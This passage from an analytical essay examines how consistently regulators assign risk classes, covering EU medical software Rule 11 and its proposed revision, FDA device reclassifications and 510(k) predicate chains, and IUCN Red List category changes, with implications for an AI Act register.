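A literal reading of the word "may" in the rule could put a great deal of software in class III, because a wrong answer from almost any diagnostic program could conceivably kill someone. Under the European Commission's 2019 guidance, the higher classes apply only if incorrect information is "reasonably likely" to lead to such harm, a phrase that isn't in the rule. The guidance isn't binding, so a manufacturer and a notified body could disagree about a device simply because one relies on the guidance and the other on the rule.

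The guidance also includes a grid adapted from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of regulators. The version below comes from a May 2025 working draft of the revised guidance, the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025). A Commission official chairs the Coordination Group, which is made up of member state representatives. The final revision came out on 17 June, according to the European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025).

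| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Six of the nine cells are class IIa. Two assessors can therefore disagree about software for a minor condition, or software that only informs a doctor, and still choose the same class. But the classes also distinguish less between products. For example, software that helps a doctor with a trivial rash gets the same class as software that lists chemotherapy options.

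### A heartbeat app

One of the draft's examples is a phone app that analyses a user's heartbeat, detects abnormalities and informs a doctor. The Medical Device Coordination Group puts the app in class IIb if the information is meant to guide the doctor's diagnosis. In the grid, this means the condition is critical and the app drives clinical management, so it helps determine what the doctor does next but doesn't make the diagnosis itself.

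A cardiologist might reasonably object that most irregular heartbeats detected by a phone require an appointment rather than an ambulance. The condition would then be serious instead of critical, and the app would be class IIa. Another assessor might accept that the condition is critical but argue that reporting a named heart rhythm disorder amounts to diagnosing it, which would put the app in class III.

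This disagreement arises partly because the example doesn't specify which "abnormalities" the app detects. They could be harmless extra beats or a rhythm that can kill within minutes. But a full list wouldn't settle how to distinguish guiding a diagnosis from making one.

A third assessor might think that the condition is only serious and that the app makes a diagnosis. This assessor would reach class IIb, the official answer, despite disagreeing with the guidance on both questions. A study that compared only the final classes would count this as agreement. The difference would matter for a later product that diagnosed a condition everyone considered critical.

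The app could also have a lower class, or none. Software for taking heart readings at home during routine check-ups is class IIa, and a fitness app isn't a medical device at all. The draft warns that its examples don't confirm any product's final class, and that a change in purpose or medical setting might change the answer. (How manufacturers word a purpose to get a lower class is a separate problem from honest disagreement.)

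### Small differences between products

Several of the draft's other examples depend on similar judgements. Software that scores depression from a patient's symptoms is class IIb, because depression counts as a serious condition and the output is a diagnosis. A psychiatrist thinking of suicidal patients might call the condition critical, which would move the software to class III.

Software that analyses images to diagnose melanoma, a skin cancer, is class III. Software that ranks chemotherapy options for patients with a certain genetic mutation is class IIa, because it only "informs" the doctor. Yet a busy doctor might nearly always choose the first drug on the list, and a bad ranking could then be as dangerous as a wrong diagnosis. The manufacturer can state that the list is only for information but can't be sure how doctors will use it. In Aiken's survey of AI classification, people also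 agreed less about a system's autonomy than about its impact.

The class of therapy software can change by two levels depending on whether a specialist chooses the therapy. The draft puts a program for depression in class IIa if a specialist does, but in class III if the program adjusts the treatment using its own diagnostic feedback. Class III comes from a separate rule on devices that both diagnose and treat. The AI Act is stricter, because adding a human reviewer isn't enough to lower the tier.

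Other boundaries are much clearer. An app that predicts ovulation to help a user conceive is class I, while software for contraception is class IIb. The two products could make the same calculations, but assessors should rarely disagree, because the class depends on the product's purpose, which is easy to find on the label. The class they agree on may still not reflect the actual risk, since some people will use the conception app to avoid pregnancy.

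### Lawyers disagree about the proposed rule

Critics usually complain that Rule 11 puts software in too high a class. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the EU's own evaluation found some "unnecessary up-classification", particularly of tools that contribute only indirectly to clinical decisions. Another firm, Gleiss Lutz, says the current rule leaves virtually no medical software in class I. This is partly because the official guidance treats providing information for medical decisions as typical of all medical software, so very little counts as "other". The draft's only class I examples under Rule 11 are the conception app and an app that turns symbols into speech for people who have difficulty communicating.

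In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a new version. Software that confers a clinical benefit and is for diagnosing, treating or otherwise managing a disease or condition would start in class I. It would move up if its output was intended for any of these situations:

- **Class III:** a critical situation with a risk of causing death or irreversible deterioration.
- **Class IIb:** a serious situation with a risk of causing serious deterioration or surgery, or driving clinical management in a critical situation.
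- **Class IIa:** a non-serious situation, driving clinical management in a serious situation, or informing it in a serious or critical one.

Gleiss Lutz concludes that such software would generally be class I, which it calls a fundamental change. But Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* concludes from the same proposal that almost all medical software would stay in class IIa or higher. Covington's *European Commission announces long-awaited proposal to simplify EU medical device regulations* (2025) says more cautiously that the change could "potentially" allow more software into class I.

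The wording better supports the Solicitors Journal's reading. Any situation is critical, serious or non-serious, and the exceptions cover all three, so it's hard to see what would remain in class I. Gleiss Lutz's reading fits the apparent aim better, since there is little point in making class I the default if nothing can stay there. Both are professional readers who had the complete text, and they disagree about the normal case rather than a borderline one.

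AESGP (2026), which represents makers of self-care products, welcomes class I as the default but warns that the wording must not make it "unattainable in practice". It wants low-risk software for non-serious situations to qualify explicitly. Bitkom (2026), a German digital industry association, objects that the exceptions are so broad that the class I default has almost no practical use. Both groups have members who would benefit from lower classes, but their reading of the exceptions seems right.

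The proposed rule might even raise the class of some software. The speech app is in class I today because it counts as "other" software. Under the proposal, an assessor could argue that the app compensates for a condition and therefore belongs in class IIa, even if the condition isn't serious. The Commission probably doesn't intend the rule to raise the class of such software.

The proposal wouldn't settle the argument about the heartbeat app either. *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, from COCIR, a trade association for medical imaging and health technology companies, criticises "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" as too open to interpretation. The last phrase could refer to the danger of the patient's disease or of a wrong output. If it means the disease, an app for a life-threatening heart rhythm is class III, however little the doctor relies on it. The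 app would also meet one of the exceptions for a lower class, but the strictest applicable rule determines the class. If the phrase means the output, the app could remain in class IIb.

Experts at a conference in early 2026 were more optimistic, saying the changes would clarify how software is classed (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*). The rule would follow the guidance's grid more closely, which might help assessors who currently ignore the grid. But it would also write the grid's vaguest terms into law.

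If lawmakers create a usable class I for medical software, assessors could well agree less often. Nearly all medical software is now in class IIa or above, so assessors rarely have to decide whether a product belongs in class I. A real choice between I and IIa would add many borderline cases, and the consequences would be large because most class I products don't need a notified body. The change may still be worthwhile if the current rule imposes expensive checks on harmless software.

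The Commission's proposal would also weaken the link between device classes and AI Act tiers by moving medical devices to another section of the Act's Annex I, where less of the Act would apply to them. Bitkom supports the move but points out that some AI devices could still be high-risk through Annex III, which lists uses such as triage of emergency patients.

None of this is law yet, and both Parliament and the Council of the European Union must agree before the rule can change. In June 2026, the Council's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) gave early 2027 as the target for Parliament's vote. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the vote would be in December.

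### How authorities settle disputes

If a manufacturer and its notified body disagree about a device's class, Article 51 of the Medical Device Regulation sends the dispute to the national authority where the manufacturer is based. Suppose a Danish company thinks its heartbeat app is class IIa, and its German notified body thinks it is IIb. The Danish authority decides after consulting the German one. If a Spanish company has the same dispute over a nearly identical app, the Spanish authority decides, and it could reach a different answer.

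The EU has two ways to prevent disagreements over a device's class. The Commission can fix the class of a device, or of a group of devices, for the entire EU, either at a member state's request or on its own initiative. Less formally, national authorities consult each other about difficult products through the Helsinki procedure. Cooley's *New European manual on borderline classification for medical devices and IVDs* (2022) explains that the Commission publishes the resulting agreements in a manual so that manufacturers and authorities can treat similar products alike.

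The manual covers classification cases, which concern the class a device belongs in, and borderline cases, which concern whether a product is a medical device at all. The authorities keep adding to it. Van Raamsdonk (2025) describes new examples in the fourth version that are relevant to makers of dental products, items for operating theatres and creams containing menthol.

Some companies sold cranberry products as medical devices for preventing or treating bladder infections. A product isn't a medical device if it works mainly by pharmacological, immunological or metabolic means, so their status depended on how cranberry acts in the body, not on how dangerous it is. Allen & Overy's *European Commission updates manual on borderline products* reports that the Commission decided in August 2017 that the products were not devices. This was its first decision under a mechanism that let member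 states refer such questions to it. The current Regulation also allows the Commission to raise them itself.

A decision like this can settle a question for every country at once, but it takes time and covers only the products it names. The manual is quicker to extend, but it isn't binding. It also records agreements, so a reader can't use it to count the products on which authorities failed to agree.

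The software guidance is itself partly a negotiated text. The May 2025 draft contains feedback from notified bodies and suggestions from AESGP. In one comment, the drafters note "differences of opinions" about whether to include some material, which they then decided to remove. Removing a disputed passage makes the guidance easier to agree on, but assessors may still face the same question when they apply it.

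Under the Commission's proposal, the European Medicines Agency would help national authorities coordinate on borderline and classification questions, and a new mechanism would handle disputes between manufacturers and notified bodies. The Council of the European Union reports that member states broadly welcome better coordination, but several want simpler procedures to avoid bottlenecks, and some consider the dispute mechanism "challenging as currently envisaged".

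### Comparing American and European classes

A device can have different classes in the United States and Europe even if the assessors agree about everything. In 2018 the FDA used its De Novo procedure to classify an Apple Watch feature that looks for irregular heart rhythms as class II, the middle of three American classes. The EU's draft guidance puts the heartbeat app it describes in class IIb, the third of four. This difference does not mean that European assessors consider such software more dangerous.

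The FDA places a device in class II if general rules aren't enough to make it reasonably safe and effective, but extra requirements for that type of device are. Europe's Rule 11 instead classifies software by how much harm a decision based on it could cause. Software that could contribute to a serious injury might therefore be class II in America, because good testing and labelling would control the risk, and class IIb in Europe, because the injury would still be serious if it happened.

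The products may also differ in ways that affect their class. The Apple feature notifies the wearer, while the app in the European example informs a doctor. A company can also state a narrower purpose in one market than in the other, so an assessor may have to treat two products with identical code as different cases.

The American reliance on precedent also changes what assessors are likely to disagree about. Once the FDA has created a device type for software that detects irregular heart rhythms, assessors have less need to debate how much harm a missed abnormality could do, but they can disagree about whether a new product is similar enough to the earlier one. Precedent should make classes more consistent, although if the first decision was wrong, later products can be put in the wrong class too.

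Researchers could separate the effects of the rules and of judgement by having one team classify the same devices under both systems, much as O'Grady and colleagues did with threatened species. Differences between assessors are easier to study within the EU, where every notified body and national authority applies the same Regulation.

### What the record of disputes leaves out

The best way to test consistency would be to give several notified bodies the same technical files and have each choose a class independently. Records of disputes are a poor substitute, because a dispute arises only if two parties notice that they disagree and at least one refuses to accept the other's classification.

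A country may have few recorded disputes because manufacturers and notified bodies nearly always agree on the class, or because notified bodies miss errors. Suppose a notified body receives 1,000 applications, and the manufacturer has chosen too low a class in 100 of them. A careful notified body might catch 70 of these errors. If one in ten of the manufacturers it corrects appeals to the national authority, there will be seven recorded disputes and 30 unnoticed errors. A careless notified body might catch only 20 errors, which at the same rate of appeal would lead to two recorded disputes and 80 unnoticed errors.

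The record is also likely to be one-sided, because a manufacturer has good reason to appeal if a notified body demands a higher class but little reason to complain if the notified body accepts one that is too low. A manufacturer that chooses too high a class may never find out. Small companies may accept a class they think is wrong because an appeal could delay the product by months.

The biggest gap concerns class I. A manufacturer that wrongly puts its software in this class usually doesn't deal with a notified body, so nobody disputes the classification unless a national authority inspects the product. Most providers of AI systems on the Annex III list will be in a similar position when they claim an exemption under Article 6(3), so a low number of disputes would be poor evidence of how many exemptions were right.

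## What reclassification records show

A tier that nobody disputes can still be wrong. Regulators sometimes move a type of device to a higher class years after everyone accepted the lower one, and biologists regularly change the categories of species. Records of these changes reveal some mistakes that don't appear in records of disputes, but they also include many changes unrelated to mistakes.

Suppose a shift planner moves from the AI Act's minimal-risk tier to its high-risk tier. There are four possible explanations:

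- The risk changed, because the provider added punctuality scores in an update.
- Knowledge improved. The planner had always used punctuality scores, but nobody outside the company that wrote the code knew this until an inspector examined it.
- The rule changed, because new guidance treated a type of data as "behaviour" for the first time.
- The first assignment was wrong. The provider knew about the scores and the rule but still chose the wrong tier.

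Only a wrong first assignment is direct evidence of inconsistency, because it means two assessors, or one assessor at two times, drew different conclusions from the same facts and rules. Such an error can be hard to distinguish from a lack of information. If the provider bought the scheduling code from another company and never asked what data it used, one official might say the provider lacked information and another that it made a mistake.

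### Genuine and non-genuine changes

Red List assessors must give a reason whenever they change a species' category. A change is "genuine" if the species' extinction risk really rose or fell, and "non-genuine" otherwise. *Extinction risk and conservation of the world's sharks and rays* lists four non-genuine reasons: new information, incorrect data in the previous assessment, a change in taxonomy, and criteria that the previous assessors applied incorrectly. An earlier set of codes, in *Measuring Global Trends in the Status of Biodiversity* (2004), had no separate code for mistakes.

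The desert rain frog of southern Africa is a recent example of a genuine change. The IUCN SSC Amphibian Specialist Group's *Updated IUCN Red List assessments improve amphibian conservation knowledge across key regions* reports that the frog moved from Near Threatened to Vulnerable because of diamond mining and planned energy projects. Over the next 20 years, industrial development could affect up to a third of its range in South Africa and two-thirds in Namibia. A change can be genuine even if most of the expected decline hasn't happened yet.

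*Downlisting and recovery of species assessed by the IUCN* (Lin, Fuller and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 1% of assessed species changed category each year from 2007 to 2024, and that only 5–33% of each year's changes were genuine. Over the whole period, 1,511 of the 163,040 assessed species had at least one genuine change. Of those that ended up in a different category, 85% had moved to a higher-risk one.

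The figures for birds show how misleading raw category changes can be. BirdLife International, which assesses birds for the Red List, reassessed 4,742 species in 2024 and changed the category of 139 (IUCN, 2025).

| | Moved to a lower category | Moved to a higher category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 7 | 25 | 32 |
| Non-genuine | 94 | 13 | 107 |
| Total | 101 | 38 | 139 |

The genuine changes left 25 bird species in more danger and seven in less. A reader who saw only the bottom row would instead conclude that birds were recovering, since far more species moved down than up.

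Of the non-genuine changes, 94 moved a species to a lower risk category and 13 to a higher one. One possible reason is that assessors make cautious estimates when they know little about a species, and later surveys find more birds than they had assumed. If so, the earlier categories were too high on average, but the assessors may have followed the rules correctly with the data they had.

### Why these counts don't give an error rate

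The 107 non-genuine changes amount to 2.3% of the birds that BirdLife reassessed. This figure includes changes due to new surveys and revised taxonomy, which the summary statistics don't separate from mistakes, so it isn't the share of birds that assessors had previously misclassified. Lin and colleagues also count listing errors as non-genuine changes, without giving a separate total.

The figure could also be too low. A team reassessing a species normally starts from the previous assessment and may keep the category unless something seems wrong with it. Judging by the experiment with 18 assessors, a new team that reassessed BirdLife's species without seeing the existing categories would probably disagree with far more than 2.3% of them.

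The yearly rate of 1% has a different problem. Most species can't change category in a given year because nobody reassesses them. *Assessment process*, from Greece's environment agency NECCA, says that assessments officially go out of date after ten years. If assessors revisited a tenth of all species each year, a 1% rate of change among all species would mean that 10% of the reassessed species had changed category. NECCA also advises teams with limited resources to concentrate on species likely to change category, which would raise that rate further.

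A category that is lowered and later raised isn't necessarily a mistake either. Lin and colleagues describe the woylie, a small Australian marsupial that came off the threatened lists in 1996 after a successful recovery. Its numbers fell by about 75% between 2001 and 2006, and it returned to the Red List as Endangered. The 1996 decision may have been premature or right at the time.

### The snow leopard

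IUCN moved the snow leopard from Endangered to Vulnerable in 2017, after 45 years in the higher category, and called the change non-genuine. According to Atlas Obscura's *Snow Leopards Are Finally No Longer Listed as Endangered*, IUCN said the species should already have been listed as Vulnerable in 2008, when assessors accidentally used a population estimate that was too low.

To be Endangered under criterion C, a species must have fewer than 2,500 mature individuals and a continuing decline. The limit for Vulnerable is 10,000. *The Snow Leopard's Shift from "Endangered" to "Vulnerable"*, by the wild cat conservation organisation Panthera, explains that the 2017 team tested the Endangered threshold with the lowest widely accepted estimate of the total population, 4,000. More than 62.5% of those cats would have to be mature for the species to exceed the threshold. On this estimate, the snow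 leopard was therefore fairly close to the cut-off, although the team also thought its numbers were falling too slowly for the Endangered category.

IUCN gave several reasons for the change. It wrote that the revised estimate corrected the earlier mistake "in combination with new information". It also expected a slower decline than before and gave conservation programmes some of the credit, so part of the improvement may have been real. The label "non-genuine" covers all of these reasons, so a researcher counting mistakes would have to decide whether to include the snow leopard's earlier classification.

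Some experts didn't accept the new category as a correction. The Snow Leopard Trust's *Red List status of snow leopard* (2018) describes a commentary in *Science* in which Charudutt Mishra, who works for the trust, and Som Ale of the University of Illinois at Chicago challenged the data and assumptions behind the move to Vulnerable. If they were right, IUCN may have replaced a sound category with a doubtful one. A reclassification shows that two sets of assessors disagreed, but doesn't prove that the later set was right.

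### How the Red List Index removes false trends

Governments use the Red List to judge whether wildlife is becoming more or less threatened, so they need to know which changes are real. The Red List Index was designed for this. Butchart, Akçakaya and colleagues, in *Measuring trends in extinction risk* (2025), explain that the index gives each species a weight from 0 for Least Concern to 5 for Extinct, with Near Threatened, Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered in between. The index is

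1 − (sum of all the weights) / (5 × number of species)

It is 1 if every species is Least Concern and 0 if every species is extinct. Data Deficient species don't count.

Before calculating a trend, researchers re-estimate the earlier categories using current knowledge, which they call back-casting. They assume that a species has always belonged in its current category unless there is evidence of a genuine change. Suppose assessors classify four frogs in 2010 and again in 2020:

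| Frog | Published in 2010 | Published in 2020 | Reason for the change | Back-cast category for 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Least Concern (0) | Least Concern (0) | none | Least Concern (0) |
| B | Endangered (3) | Vulnerable (2) | a survey found more frogs | Vulnerable (2) |
| C | Endangered (3) | Near Threatened (1) | an error in 2010 | Near Threatened (1) |
| D | Vulnerable (2) | Endangered (3) | a disease killed many frogs | Vulnerable (2) |
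| **Index** | **0.60** | **0.70** | | **0.75** |

The index rises from 0.60 to 0.70 with the published categories, which suggests that the frogs' prospects improved. It falls from 0.75 to 0.70 with the back-cast categories, which correctly reflects the one real change.

The amphibian assessment described earlier used the same method. The share of Data Deficient species fell from 22.5% in 2004 to 11.3% in the latest assessment, which means many species entered the figures for the first time. *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats* reports that, after back-casting, the threatened share was 37.9% in 1980, 39.4% in 2004 and 40.7% in the latest assessment. This modest rise is supposed to reflect only real deterioration.

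Back-casting can also hide real changes. If a frog species declined before anyone had counted it, researchers may have no evidence of the decline and will assume that its category never changed. The result also depends on assessors correctly judging which changes are genuine. Butchart and colleagues calculate confidence intervals that allow for Data Deficient species and the gaps between assessments, but they leave uncertainty in the underlying assessments for future work, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

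The index is meant to measure extinction risk, so it discards the changes most relevant to consistency. Researchers could still learn from those changes by comparing the published categories with the back-cast ones, though they would have to separate errors from new information. In the example, two of the four frogs had a published category for 2010 that assessors later rejected. *Tracking the rising extinction risk of sharks and rays* provides a spreadsheet of both sets of categories for species in the Northeast Atlantic and Mediterranean, which would be a good place to start.

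### Five changes to the rules for medical devices

Device regulators usually reclassify a whole type of product at once. The table shows five decisions by the European Commission and the FDA.

| Device | Decision | Class before | Class after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip, knee and shoulder replacements (EU) | August 2005 | IIb | III |
| Automated external defibrillators (US) | January 2015 | III | III, now with premarket approval |
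| Transvaginal mesh for prolapse (US) | January 2016 | II | III |
| Metal-on-metal hip replacements (US) | February 2016 | III | III, now with premarket approval |
| Electroconvulsive therapy devices, for some uses (US) | December 2018 | III | II |

France and the United Kingdom asked for the European reclassification of joint replacements. In Directive 2005/50/EC, the Commission accepted that these joints bear complex forces, that surgeons were implanting them in younger people who would need them for longer, and that operations to replace a failed joint carry extra risks. It also wanted better long-term clinical data before the joints were sold. The higher class applied from September 2007, but joints already on the market had until 2009 or 2010 to comply, depending on how a notified body had checked them.

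It's hard to give a single cause for moving hip replacements to class III. The risk had arguably grown because the patients were changing. Regulators had also learned more about how implants fail. But a cautious official might have put hip replacements in class III from the start, simply because a failed hip is difficult to replace. The Commission didn't have to choose between these explanations, because it could justify the new class without deciding whether the old one had been wrong.

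Transvaginal mesh is an implant that surgeons insert through the vagina to support organs that have dropped out of place. The FDA put surgical mesh in class II in 1988, when surgeons mainly used it to repair hernias, and cleared the first mesh product for transvaginal use in 2002. It warned doctors about complications in 2008 and said in 2011 that serious ones were not rare. It proposed moving transvaginal mesh to class III in 2014 and did so in January 2016. Makers then had until July 2018 to apply for premarket approval. In April 2019 the FDA ordered the companies still selling the mesh to stop because they hadn't shown that its benefits outweighed its risks.

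The complications were new information, so on the Red List's terms this would probably be a non-genuine change. But the FDA could also have decided differently in 2002, when it judged mesh for prolapse similar enough to existing mesh although surgeons would put it in a different part of the body. The FDA left mesh for prolapse repair through the abdomen in class II, which suggests the place and method of implantation mattered more than the material.

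### When the class and the duties don't match

Metal-on-metal hips and external defibrillators were already in class III, but their makers had been able to use the lighter 510(k) route. When Congress created the modern device classes in 1976, it let class III devices of types already on the market use this route until the FDA required premarket approval for them. The arrangement was meant to be temporary, and in 1990 Congress told the FDA to either move each remaining type to a lower class or require approval for it.

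Many types were still waiting almost two decades later. In *Medical Devices* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA had reviewed 342 submissions for class III devices through the lighter route in fiscal years 2003 to 2007. It cleared 228 (67%). The cleared devices belonged to 24 types, 20 of which could still use the route in October 2008. The GAO urged the FDA to deal with them quickly. The FDA agreed but didn't give a timetable.

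The FDA required approval for defibrillators in 2015, after receiving about 72,000 reports of failures in less than ten years. In 2016, 40 years after the 1976 law and seven years after the GAO's report, it did the same for metal-on-metal hips, which can shed metal particles that damage bone and tissue. Until then, anyone could look up the devices' class, but the duties that were supposed to go with it didn't apply. Disagreement about the class did not cause the delay.

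Some of the 24 types may have been in too high a class, so the GAO's figures don't show that all of them were dangerous. In 2018, for example, the FDA moved electroconvulsive therapy devices, which treat severe mental illness by passing an electric current through the brain, down to class II for catatonia and for severe depressive episodes in certain patients aged 13 and over. For other uses, such as schizophrenia, the devices stayed in class III and now needed premarket approval.

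This move to a lower class didn't make manufacturers' work much easier. They had been using the 510(k) route while the devices were in class III, and they still had to use it in class II. The FDA also added requirements for testing and patient warnings. A researcher who counted changes of class would record a relaxation for electroconvulsive therapy and no change for metal-on-metal hips, although the rules became stricter for both.

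### How quickly each field corrects a tier

The Red List has rules on timing that device law lacks. Lin and colleagues explain that a species normally has to stay below the thresholds of its old category for five years before it can move down, but should move up immediately if an urgent threat appears. The wait protects species from a hasty downgrade after a few good breeding seasons. It also means that a downward move usually comes at least five years after the real improvement began. IUCN's criteria waive the wait if the original listing was a mistake, so the reason assessors give can affect how soon the category changes.

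According to IUCN, an incorrect number kept the snow leopard in the wrong category for nine years. The FDA took about four and a half years after its 2011 warning on mesh to move it to the higher class, and makers then had another two and a half years to apply for approval. Before the FDA reclassifies a type of device, it has to consult an advisory panel, publish a proposal and consider comments, partly because companies can lose a market as a result. These two cases don't show which field is faster on average.

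More people can start a change to the Red List than to a medical device's class. Akçakaya and colleagues say that anyone who knows a species and has done the online training can submit or contribute to an assessment, which reviewers and IUCN staff then check. IUCN's *Assessment Petitions* says that people can also challenge a listing, but only on the basis of the criteria and the supporting documents. In the United States, the FDA can reclassify a device on its own initiative or on a petition from an interested person, such as a manufacturer. Under the EU directive that applied in 2005, a member state could ask the Commission to reclassify a device. Patients with a failed implant could report it but couldn't start the EU procedure themselves.

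Neither field rewrites its old decisions, although the Red List comes closer. IUCN doesn't accept petitions against listings that have since been replaced, but researchers re-estimate the old categories for the index. Device regulators don't seem to do anything similar. The FDA's 2016 order raised the class of transvaginal mesh from then on, without specifying which class the product should have had in 2002. Calculating what share of device reclassifications were genuine therefore requires going through the decisions one by one.

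Rule changes also make it harder to compare classifications over time. The Red List's criteria have stayed the same since 2001, partly because new thresholds would make old and new categories hard to compare, but its guidelines do change. Until 2022, assessors could list a species as Near Threatened because it depended on conservation work, even if its extinction risk was low. Akçakaya and colleagues explain that IUCN dropped this option because species in any category can depend on conservation. A bird could therefore move from Near Threatened to Least Concern even if neither its situation nor what people knew about it had changed.

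### What an AI register would need to record

A public register that gave only each AI system's current tier would have all of these problems. Finland's national Red List is a better model. According to *Reasons for change*, the list shows each species' previous category and the reason for any change, so readers can base conclusions about trends on genuine changes alone.

Records of AI systems would need more detail than records of species because AI systems change faster. A provider can update a shift planner every month, while a frog's biology stays much the same between assessments. For each assessment, the register would have to keep the description, stated purpose and software version that the assessor used, along with the version of the law and guidance that applied. Without these, readers could not tell whether a system changed tier because a redesign changed its risk or because a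 rule was reinterpreted.

For each change of tier, the register should also include:

- what the first assessor knew or could have found out, which helps separate new information from a mistake
- every reason for the change, with the main one marked and a separate code for errors, so that a case like the snow leopard doesn't disappear under one label
- the duties before and after the change, since metal-on-metal hips got stricter rules without changing class
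- the date when the system or the evidence changed, as well as the date of the decision
- who asked for the change, who decided it, and whether they had seen the previous tier

Suppose a register covers 1,000 AI systems, of which 200 are high-risk one year and 170 the next. Forty systems moved out of the high-risk tier and ten moved in. Of the 40 that moved out, ten had been redesigned, 18 moved because of new guidance, and 12 had providers who had misread the rules. All ten that moved in had gained a risky feature. A register should also record reassessments that left the tier unchanged.

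The raw total of high-risk systems fell by 15% because the guidance and the readings changed. If officials reassign the first year's tiers using the new guidance and the corrected readings, both years have 170 high-risk systems. Ten systems became less risky and ten became more so, which left the total the same.

The 12 mistakes are the direct evidence of inconsistency, but the error rate depends on how many systems the authority checked. If it reassessed all 1,000, the rate is 1.2%. If it reassessed only 300, the rate is 4%, and the other 700 may contain more mistakes. The rate would also be misleading if the authority had picked the 300 because it was suspicious of them, or had checked only systems in the high-risk tier, where it couldn't have found providers that had wrongly claimed an exemption.

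Deciding the reason for a change takes judgement, and assessors may disagree about it as much as they do about the tier. A provider correcting its own tier has an incentive to blame unclear guidance instead of admitting a mistake, and an authority may prefer to call its own mistake "new information". The register should therefore keep the evidence behind each reason, so that someone else can classify the changes again and check the counts.

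## Gaming of device classes and species listings

Whoever describes a case to an assessor often has a stake in the result. Gaming means shaping the description, design or timing of a case to get a preferred tier without a matching change in risk. For example, a company is gaming if it leaves a dangerous feature out of its product's stated purpose to reach a lower class, but not if it removes the feature, because that makes the product safer.

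People can influence a tier, or escape the duties that come with it, in four main ways:

- wording the stated purpose, for example by selling a heart monitor "for fitness"
- choosing a favourable comparison or assessor, such as an older device that passed easily
- pressing the decision-maker through lobbying or petitions
- changing the facts before anyone assesses them, for example by felling a forest before a rare bird moves in

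All four can look the same whether or not anyone meant to game the system. Researchers have found many outcomes that suit an industry, but much less evidence of intent.

### A broadly worded purpose

When American surgeons reconstruct a breast, they often support the implant with surgical mesh or sheets of skin tissue with the cells removed. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* explains that the FDA cleared these products through the 510(k) route for general soft tissue repair. In March 2019, the agency said it had never cleared or approved them for breast reconstruction. It wants the skin products to have premarket approval for this use, but no manufacturer had obtained it by early 2025.

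The broad wording let manufacturers benefit from sales for breast surgery without the trials that the FDA would have required. But this doesn't show that they chose the wording for that reason. The products do repair soft tissue, and surgeons decide whether to use them in breasts. The rules also make it hard to seek the narrower purpose, since approval requires trials in breast surgery and a manufacturer can't promote the product for that use until it is approved. A sales plan aimed at breast surgeons would be much better evidence of intent.

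### How small differences add up

The 510(k) route lets a manufacturer choose its own predicate, which may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes predicate creep, in which a series of small changes in materials, power sources or the part of the body treated can add up.

Suppose reviewers accepted any artificial hip whose ball was up to 10% wider than its predicate's. (The FDA has no such rule.) Manufacturers could get from a 28 mm ball to a 60 mm one in eight steps (28 × 1.1⁸) without any reviewer comparing the two.

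A manufacturer can also cite different predicates for different features of a device. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the history of DePuy's ASR XL hip, which the FDA cleared in July 2008 without a clinical study. The hip combined a porous surface for bone to grow into, a metal ball moving against a metal cup, and very large balls of 57 to 63 mm. DePuy cited different predicates for these features, and none had all three. Some of the predicates for the large balls were partial hip replacements, in which the metal moves against the patient's own cartilage.

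The researchers found 95 devices in the hip's ancestry, going back more than five decades. The claim of equivalence for the metal-on-metal design ultimately relied on three hips from before 1976. Manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients with them needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hips.

The ASR XL had the same problem. In 2010, the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy had withdrawn the hip in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and it recalled the hip worldwide in 2010.

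The ancestry shows that DePuy's comparisons were favourable, but it does not show that the company expected the hip to fail. An honest manufacturer using the 510(k) route would also have had to combine predicates, since no predicate had all three features. Ardaugh and colleagues mainly blame the procedure for allowing a high-risk device to reach patients this way.

Surgical meshes also have long chains of predicates. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, studied all 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. The 77 meshes had 771 ancestral predicates in total, but only 400 were different devices, because many meshes shared ancestors. The chains that could be traced to their start ended at six meshes sold before 1976, when manufacturers didn't have to prove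 that a device was safe or effective. Zargar and Carr found no public clinical data for any of the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants.

Manufacturers had recalled three of the 400 ancestors because of serious flaws in their design or materials. Of the 74 new meshes with known predicates, 12 (16%) descended from at least one of these three. But each recalled mesh had been on the market for three to five years before its recall, so a company that cited one during that time may not have known it was flawed. A later mesh may also not share its ancestor's flaw, and Zargar and Carr acknowledge that it is hard to tell how often flaws are passed on.

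AI devices reach the American market in the same way. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) found that more than a third of those cleared between 2019 and 2021 were compared directly with devices without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain of predicates. Only a few recalls might have involved the AI itself, so these findings raise concern about the comparisons but don't prove that they have caused harm.

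### Recalled predicates

A manufacturer can even use a recalled device as a predicate, unless the FDA formally removed it from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) studied 156 devices that had class I recalls from 2017 to 2021. (Class I is the most serious kind of recall but the least risky class of device.) Of the 127 devices whose predicates the researchers identified, 56 (44%) had used a predicate with a class I recall. Devices based on such predicates were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a class I recall later.

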